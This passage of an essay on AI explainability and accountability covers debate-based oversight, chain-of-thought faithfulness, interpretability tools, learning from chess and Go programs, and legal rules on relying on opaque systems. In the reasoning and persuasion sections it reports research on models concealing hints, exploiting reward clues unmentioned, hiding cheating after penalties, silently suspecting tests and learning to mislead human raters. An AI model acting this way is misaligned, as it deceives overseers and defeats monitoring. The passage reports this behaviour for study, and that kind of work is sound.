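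In return, an honest prover needs an argument that doesn't fail when one piece of it is slightly doubtful. Suppose each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is never more than *ρ* times ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. A ten-step proof fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be it, each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 10.

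The number of debates developers need before training teaches a model anything grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, they need about 1,000 debates for an argument like the one about the drug. They need 100,000 for an argument that splits each claim into ten essential steps, which is no better than picking steps to check at random.

A prover whose only argument is true but fragile will therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such an argument from a false one, and rejecting both is safer. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and keep debate for conclusions that draw on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The case for emptying the reservoir might qualify if it rested on a dozen gauges and a sample of cloudy water, but not if it depended on one reading. Brown-Cohen and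 colleagues defined stability wrongly in an early version of the theorem, and three of them later found and repaired the error.

Even the corrected theorem shows only that training would reward correct answers on average, not that the judge will be right in any particular debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists what else would have to be true before anyone could call a system safe on these grounds. The system must have become good at debating, and success at debating must mean that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest once people are using it, and they must be using it where a few errors are tolerable. Errors in managing the reservoir are harder to tolerate than a spoiled laboratory experiment, which can be repeated, because the farmers can't refill the reservoir in August.

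### What the council would be left with

Suppose the council does hold a debate about whether half-empty would have been enough. The systems end up disagreeing about one gauge, an engineer goes out to read it, and the side that said "no" wins. The councillors then have a conclusion that a capable opponent tried to refute, in an argument about this reservoir rather than the system's record at others. A farmer can check the transcript to see whether anyone raised his objection and what the answer was. If the gauge later proves faulty, everyone will know which ruling to reopen.

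Judges may still understand little. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman described the hope behind this work as reaching a point where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". But a debate saves time by showing the judge only one path through the argument. The judge who learned that 763 is not prime knows that the total of 169 is wrong, but doesn't know the correct total.

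Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a debate on one question and then asked them a different question about the same subject, to test whether they could use what they had learned. For instance, people who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the question they had just seen debated, but the group was too small to rule out guessing. So a councillor who had correctly judged the debate about this reservoir might still have to ask the system about the one upstream.

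## Can an AI explain its reasoning truthfully and in terms people grasp?

After a debate, the councillors might be sure that half-empty would not have been enough but still not know why. They could ask the system to explain its order. A useful explanation would have to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the order, and simple enough for the councillors to understand. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy. A printout of every multiplication inside the model would be faithful, but nobody could read it, while a clear story about water under the dam might not describe what produced the order.

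In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. Some pathways inside the model estimated the total, others determined that it ended in 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, then carry the 1. This explanation was easy to follow but didn't match how the model had computed the answer.

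The explanation was still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, because anyone can check it. Judges sometimes sense who ought to win and only then find the law that supports that outcome, and an appeal court can review the law without asking whether the judge found it before or after deciding. A forum can likewise accept an unfaithful explanation if it can check every step and the steps are enough to justify the decision.

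Faithfulness matters more when people can't check everything, or when they want to know what the system will do next. Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan because of her postcode but gives her debts as the reason. Her debts might justify the refusal, but the system will also refuse her neighbour, who owes nothing, and nobody could have predicted that from the explanation.

### A pawn that decides the game

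Simplifying an explanation can remove the detail that determined the decision. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chess, involving AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. In AlphaZero's plan, the bishop first goes further forward so that Black will push a pawn to chase it away, then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Three moves later, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. With the pawn pushed, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose.

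A commentator could truthfully say that White gave up the queen to get its other pieces into play. That is enough for spectators, who won't have to play the position. But a student who learned only this might give up her queen in a game where the pawn hadn't moved.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) argues that a simplification has to keep the relationships that matter for its intended use. The farmers don't need the equations for how water moves through clay. But if the order depended on a single gauge, an explanation that mentions only water and soil omits the one thing they could have had someone check.

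### Hints that go unmentioned

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If people could rely on this text, reading it would be the easiest way to learn why a model reached a conclusion.

Researchers test whether a model explains its reasoning truthfully by planting something that influences its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions but gave other reasons for their choice. Only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned the pattern. Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead cut the written reasoning short or put mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the correct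 answer, so the written reasoning did not always produce it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models, trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Saving space doesn't explain the omissions, because the reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it. The researchers also trained models in settings where a planted clue pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the clue almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of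 cases.

Such reasoning is more useful for auditing a system than for explaining one decision. If an improper influence appears in the reasoning for only a quarter of the decisions it affects, the reasoning for any single decision will probably leave it out. But an auditor who reads the reasoning for ten affected decisions has a 94% chance of finding at least one mention, assuming the omissions are independent. At a rate of 2%, she would need to read about 150 cases to have the same chance. If some kinds of influence never appear in the reasoning, reading more cases will not reveal them.

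The evaluation group METR objected that these hints were too easy, since a model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out. When METR's researchers used clues that took several steps to decode, the models nearly always wrote the steps down. Faithfulness seems to depend on the task as well as the model, and *Lie to Me* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier experiments. The paper also describes work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the text to catch problems. A model can seem faithful on this kind of test and still be hard to monitor because it omits important factors.

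Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models give the same answer to two contradictory questions and argue for it differently each time. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, though not entirely.

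Responsible-sounding language also doesn't show that an AI's reasoning is sound. When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on deliberately contrary rules, the models used phrases associated with safety, such as "setting boundaries", to justify keeping secrets.

### Less to read

Developers can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised it for writing this, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The reasoning can also become harder to understand. When Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert rule-breaking, o3's reasoning contained ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in senses that the researchers struggled to interpret.

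METR's result is reassuring only if models have to write down their steps to solve hard problems, and this is becoming less true. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning might still give the council a few helpful paragraphs, but they would be weaker evidence of what led to the order.

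### Turning activations into words

Researchers can also look inside the model. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that earlier tools for studying activations taught researchers a great deal, but that the tools' outputs "don't speak for themselves" and need interpretation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to describe a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in plain English. They train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Both copies earn a greater reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. If the second copy can recover the numbers,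 the description must have carried a good deal of the information in them.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions showed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other means. They also gave the tool to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

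But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true or readable descriptions. A description could contain a false detail and still be good enough to recover most of the numbers. Even a true description of an activation shows only what the model was representing at that moment. The system might represent both the cloudy water and the price of wheat, and researchers would have to change each one and watch the output to learn which led to the order.

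Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors with it, and that the company already runs these monitors on models in use. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's researchers had made a similar shift a year earlier, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular problems, as they explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

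Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most individual neurons have a function people can understand, even in very large models, and that the field gave up on studying them directly because it misread a few early examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers may be able to explain much more than they do now. But a list of what each neuron does would still be far too long for a council, and somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

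Some of what a network represents may also have no everyday name. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded familiar ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its superior play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. This suggests that explaining a system's reasoning in existing words might lose the most where the system is furthest ahead of people, and that people would have to learn new concepts to follow it there.

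### Teaching chess champions something new

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people such concepts. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help it solve a task, and looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it considered worse, and searched for a set of weights *v* that satisfied

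*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along a worse one. In other words, the concept had to be more strongly present in the play that AlphaZero chose. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured solutions with as few non-zero weights as possible, to strip out irrelevant information.

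To find advanced ideas, the researchers focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating it. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, keeping the concept only if this version learned more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

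They also wanted concepts that were new to people. They recorded AlphaZero's activations for positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the first set than from the second. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. Passing the filter shows that a concept was poorly represented in that sample of human games, which falls slightly short of showing that no one had ever thought of it.

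The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards |
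|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's play and 24 of 51 afterwards. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, worse on two and the same on three. That is encouraging, but four people is a very small sample, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept. They report no comparison group of grandmasters who did both rounds without seeing AlphaZero's play. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong already do.

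If the improvement was real, the grandmasters could apply the ideas to new cases, one of the abilities Hills requires for understanding why. They could also explain parts of individual plans. One wrote that a quiet queen move was useful because it stopped a knight from advancing and protected a pawn. But the researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Someone can therefore learn a concept from an AI well enough to use it and still have trouble explaining it to a forum.

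### What Go players learned

Go provides evidence about many more people. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the researchers used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human play had changed little for 66 years, then improved after AlphaGo's victory.

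Further tests suggest that the players did more than memorise the programs' moves. By move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game in the database, yet moves well after that point also improved. Players also made better moves just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would not have helped. They began to leave known sequences earlier, and the moves with which they did so improved nearly twice as much as other moves.

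A comparison of Go play before and after 2016 can't show by itself that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The article also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

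Some of the change may still be imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that agreement between human moves and a program's choices has risen steeply since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying AI solutions and passing them on. Human players also remain far weaker than the programs, so people can evidently learn some of a superior system's reasons without coming close to learning them all. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. With that gap, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

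### A model that teaches on purpose

AlphaZero and the Go programs played moves but didn't explain them, so people had to work out the reasons themselves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, to find out why their ideas fail. A student could, for example, leave the pawn where it was, give up the queen anyway and see how Black wins.

Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, and colleagues proposed in *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that language models should actively help people understand them. In a conversation, the model would work out what the user knows, as a good teacher does, and adapt its explanations to that. The user would gradually learn how the model thinks, including concepts people don't yet have. The water authority's system might find that a councillor thinks of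 seepage as an ordinary leak, and start its explanation from there.

Kim and colleagues accept that such conversations will not give a complete account of the model and are poorly suited to a model that might be deceiving its user. A model that can detect what a councillor misunderstands can also work out which false explanation she would believe. The conversations are also hard to evaluate, because the result depends partly on the person.

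Zhu and colleagues cite two education experiments which suggest that the design of the teaching matters a great deal. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics practice on nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that offered hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Greg Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class, and in less time.

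In both experiments, the teachers already knew the subject and had given the tutors solutions or guidance. Nobody could do that for a conclusion that only the AI understood. The AI might teach it just as clearly, but no teacher could notice if a step was wrong.

### Explanations that only raise confidence

People often trust an AI more when it explains its answers, whether or not the answers are right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and people did no better with them than when the AI showed only its confidence in each answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models raised people's confidence in the answers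 even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

Developers may be teaching models to give convincing but wrong answers when they train them on people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models this way on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. The training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 points for the programming problems.

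Nobody had told the models to mislead people, but on the reading questions they learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for false answers. They also learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried and were harder to read. The models were small by today's standards, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. But an official with many files to approve may not have ten minutes for each.

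Explanations can reduce misplaced trust if they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people caught more of its mistakes when it highlighted its route, because they could see where the line ran through a wall. Written directions did not help in the same way when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze. Similarly, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

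The council could test whether the councillors had understood the system's explanation by giving them the readings from the dam upstream, without the system's advice, and asking what the authority should do there and why. Asking them whether they found the explanation clear would reveal little about their understanding.

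## Who answers when people act on a conclusion they cannot defend?

If both the councillors and the director fail that test, nobody at the meeting can explain why the authority had to empty the reservoir. But somebody decided to act on the system's order, and a forum can hold people to account for relying on something they don't understand.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot in 2022 about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral, and it told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, so the airline refused his claim and then argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and it didn't have to work out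 why the chatbot had made the mistake. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

### Answering for reliance

A forum judging whether an official was right to rely on an opaque system can ask whether she needed one. COMPAS, the secret risk-scoring program in the *Loomis* case, may not have been necessary. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate. A court that could have used such a formula needs a good reason for preferring a secret one.

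The forum can also ask how she tested the system and what she allowed it to do. A hospital that tried Epic's sepsis warnings on its own patients before relying on them would have learned how many cases the tool missed. The water authority could let its system lower a reservoir by up to a tenth on its own and require two engineers to approve anything more. Rost points out that delegation works partly because people can take the power back. But nobody can undo an order that has already emptied a reservoir, so the authority has to set the limits beforehand.

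People also have to answer for ignoring warnings. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing accounting software called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the branch manager. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, partly because English law presumes that a computer is working properly unless someone produces evidence that it isn't. Branch managers had reported faults for years, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that the software had bugs that could have caused the shortfalls. Even without understanding the code, officials could have asked why so many people with clean records appeared to be stealing.

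Parliament did not overturn most of those convictions until 2024. An institution that relies on a system it can't explain should plan for mistakes much earlier, by setting up ways for people to appeal and be compensated for the damage. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Rost discusses, argues that even a perfectly benevolent authority dominates people who cannot effectively contest its decisions. So the water authority owes the farmers a way to challenge the order, and compensation if engineers later find that the dam was sound, no matter how good the system's record is.

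### A different question

Suppose officials in Arkansas had compared several systems, tested the best one on thousands of past assessments and set up an appeals office before they let software set people's hours of home care. If a woman asked why she now gets less help, they could tell her about these steps, but that wouldn't explain why her hours were cut. She could believe everything they said and still not know whether the system had made a mistake about her, or what to write on the appeal form.

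The officials also have to justify using a system that gives no reasons for a decision like this. If people are entitled to know why they have lost their care, good test results alone can't justify that choice. So a forum that takes reliance seriously may conclude that the officials should have used something else. The objection limits where officials may use opaque systems, but it doesn't show that nobody answers for those systems.

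In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh observes that philosophers usually discuss responsibility by asking whether the agent controlled what she did and knew what she was doing. He also considers the person affected by the action, who may demand reasons. In his view, the people who develop and use an AI system owe that person an explanation, and technical work on explainable AI matters because it can help them give one.

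On this view, a report that satisfies a regulator may still not give the woman the explanation she is owed. But she may not need the system's full reasoning. If she wants to appeal, it might be enough to know which answers on her assessment led to the cut in her hours. Coeckelbergh's view is harder to apply when nobody can explain even that much. Hardly anyone would let a dam collapse because the authority couldn't explain the danger to the farmers, so other duties must sometimes outweigh the duty to explain. They seem much less likely to do so in home care, where human assessors made the decisions before the software was introduced.

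In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue that opacity can't be what makes responsibility for AI special, because people often don't know or fully control what produces their own actions. They draw on philosophers who think we hold people responsible partly to make them better at responding to reasons. A manager who learns that he interrupts only his female colleagues may have no idea why he does it, but being asked about it still gives him a reason to watch himself and stop.

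Vallor and her colleagues at the University of Edinburgh likewise treat answerability as something organisations can build. Before switching a system on, an office could decide who will reply to complaints, who can change a decision, and how complaints will reach the developers. This is a good account of how an institution learns from its mistakes, but the woman may still not get the reason she came for. The office could give her one by sending a nurse to reassess her and explain the result, but this would sometimes replace a better decision with a worse one, and the loss would grow as the system's decisions improved relative to the nurse's.

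Vallor and Vierkant think there is a real accountability gap because AI systems are not vulnerable to the people they affect. People who answer to one another are vulnerable to one another. A doctor who harms a patient, for example, can feel guilt and lose her licence. An AI system has nothing comparable at stake, so any consequences have to fall on people.

### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can easily fall on the wrong people. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, warns that when an automated system fails, the human nearest the controls may take the blame, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck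 open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the equipment had signalled it to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Much of the blame fell on them.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but also that the software made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks and that Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The company had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine for hours when it nearly always works,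 which people do badly.

An official who signs off on conclusions she can't follow may be in a worse position, because paying attention wouldn't help her much. If she approves a hundred care decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than five minutes for each, and she may find nothing in the files to show which one is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". An overseer can intervene usefully only if she can recognise when something is wrong and has the power to change it.

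Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing the work. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the doctor on duty reviews its warnings, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches whether the software's performance drifts. Each can answer for a task that a person can do. The council should likewise hear from the board that bought the dam system and the vendor that maintains it, as well as the director who had ten days to obey.

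### What courts and legislators require

Some legal rules require reasons, some require evidence of reliability, and some require a responsible human. Which of these a rule requires largely determines whether an AI system could satisfy it when people cannot follow the system's reasoning.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Could reasoning that no human can follow satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) | A responsible human with reasons of his own | Yes, as long as the score does not decide the sentence |
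| EU data protection law after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) | Reasons | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A responsible human | Yes, if overseers can tell when the system is failing |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons | Only if a person can explain the main elements of the decision |
| US judicial review of agencies | Reasons from the agency | Not unless the agency has reasons of its own, or judges accept evidence of reliability instead |
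| Draft US Rule of Evidence 707 | Reliability | Yes, with strong enough test results |

Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge noted, among other things, that COMPAS rated him a high risk. He objected that he couldn't challenge the score because its maker kept the method secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the facts about himself that went into the score and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court told judges not to use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and to explain which other factors support the sentence.

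This protects defendants only if the score makes no difference. If a high score leads a judge to add a year, his other reasons don't explain that year. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

European law gives the person affected a stronger claim. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a phone company refused an Austrian customer a 10-euro-a-month contract. She had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data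 subjects are entitled to explanations*, because she must be able to understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a complex formula or a list of every step would not be enough either.

SCL also reports that the Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An agency can find this out by rerunning the check with altered data, even if nobody understands the system. If she would have passed with two more years at her current address, she can at least dispute how long she has lived there. But she still wouldn't know what connects her address with unpaid phone bills, and the Court did not say that such information would always be enough. A company that used a system nobody could understand would be taking a considerable legal risk. If it claims that an explanation would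 reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the secret against her rights.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand each system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It doesn't require that overseers be able to follow the system's reasoning, but being able to override the output helps little if they can't tell when they should.

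Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when such a system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. If asked, the organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations. A manager who consulted an opaque ranking of job applicants but had her own reasons for rejecting one of them could comply. If she simply followed the ranking, she would have no main elements to explain. The right does not cover critical infrastructure such as water supply, so the farmers probably couldn't use it.

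Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amended *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so Article 86 appears to have applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so someone who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today might be told that no system counts as high-risk yet.

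When an American agency relies on AI to make a decision, judges can strike the decision down as arbitrary unless the agency shows a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. They generally consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend the decision with better reasons that an AI generates later. This seems to rule out acting on a conclusion that no official can explain.

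Judges often defer to agencies on technical questions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how courts came to rely on whether an agency had kept a record, given reasons and followed the right procedure, because they could not easily judge the science themselves. During deliberations over a clean-air case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In 2018 an Arkansas judge struck down the rule that had introduced the home-care algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change, so he did not have to decide whether the algorithm's cuts to people's hours were justified.

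US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 as high-impact. Caputo proposes a dossier for each system, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to hold a new public procedure. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, and a single audit could support thousands of decisions. But judicial review would shift towards the system's reliability, and the woman in Arkansas would again get an answer about the system rather than her own case.

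Reliability may be the right requirement in a trial, because a jury mainly needs to know whether the evidence is true. US federal judges apply a reliability test to expert witnesses that also covers any AI the experts used, but no equally clear rule covers other witnesses' use of AI. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt University law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin would apply the hearsay rule to such statements. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, but it has exceptions that could also let in some AI evidence.

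The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has proposed a new Rule 707 instead. In the latest draft, anyone who offers an AI system's output without an expert witness would have to show that it meets the standards for expert testimony. They would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should usually exclude output from systems that nobody can explain, but an expert can overcome the problem by describing how the system was trained and producing, for example, validation studies that show a low error rate. Judges should also consider whether those tests resembled the case at hand, and whether people independent of the developer could examine the system. Brewer's doubts about judges who can't assess experts apply here too, though an error rate is easier to understand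 than the science behind it.

The rule may never take effect. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance a revised version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

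### Who vouches for AI-written mathematics?

Mathematicians have tried to settle the matter without waiting for legislators. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a group of mathematicians and other scholars published in June 2026, states that responsibility for published results "remains exclusively with the human authors", whatever tools they used. Under the declaration, authors must answer for whether their arguments are correct and adequate and whether they have cited earlier work properly. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

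An author can meet the first of these duties without understanding the argument. If Alpöge published the Riemann proof as a paper, he could point to the independent computer checks to show it was correct. But he couldn't use a proof checker to find out whose ideas Claude had used. The Declaration notes that AI models often fail to credit the work they draw on, and asks authors to search for the sources themselves and to say so when they can't find them. Alpöge would have to search through mathematics he had not yet mastered.

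The Declaration leaves open whether authors must be able to explain their results. It lists requirements that mathematical organisations might set, such as human descriptions of an AI's central arguments, formal verification and outside review. An incomprehensible proof could pass a formal check, but nobody could write a human description of its central argument. Weinreich complains that the Declaration leaves signatories too much room for interpretation, and that people can now be authors "without understanding or responsibility". Understanding takes time, though, and Weinreich observes that explaining a whole paper in full to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course.

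Elish's warning applies to the word "exclusively". An established professor who puts his name to an AI's proof has chosen to take the risk, but a doctoral student whose supervisor wants five papers a year has much less choice. The company that sold them the system carries none of the responsibility. The Declaration calls on companies that collaborate with mathematicians to meet the same standards as everyone else, but it names nobody who could make them comply.

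The people who check the proofs may also depend on these companies for funding. Weinreich describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians evaluated proofs by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies funded the project, and some of their money went to research grants for the referees. The referees may well have judged every proof fairly, but an outsider who can't follow the proofs has to trust that they did.

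## Do people accept decisions whose reasons they cannot follow?

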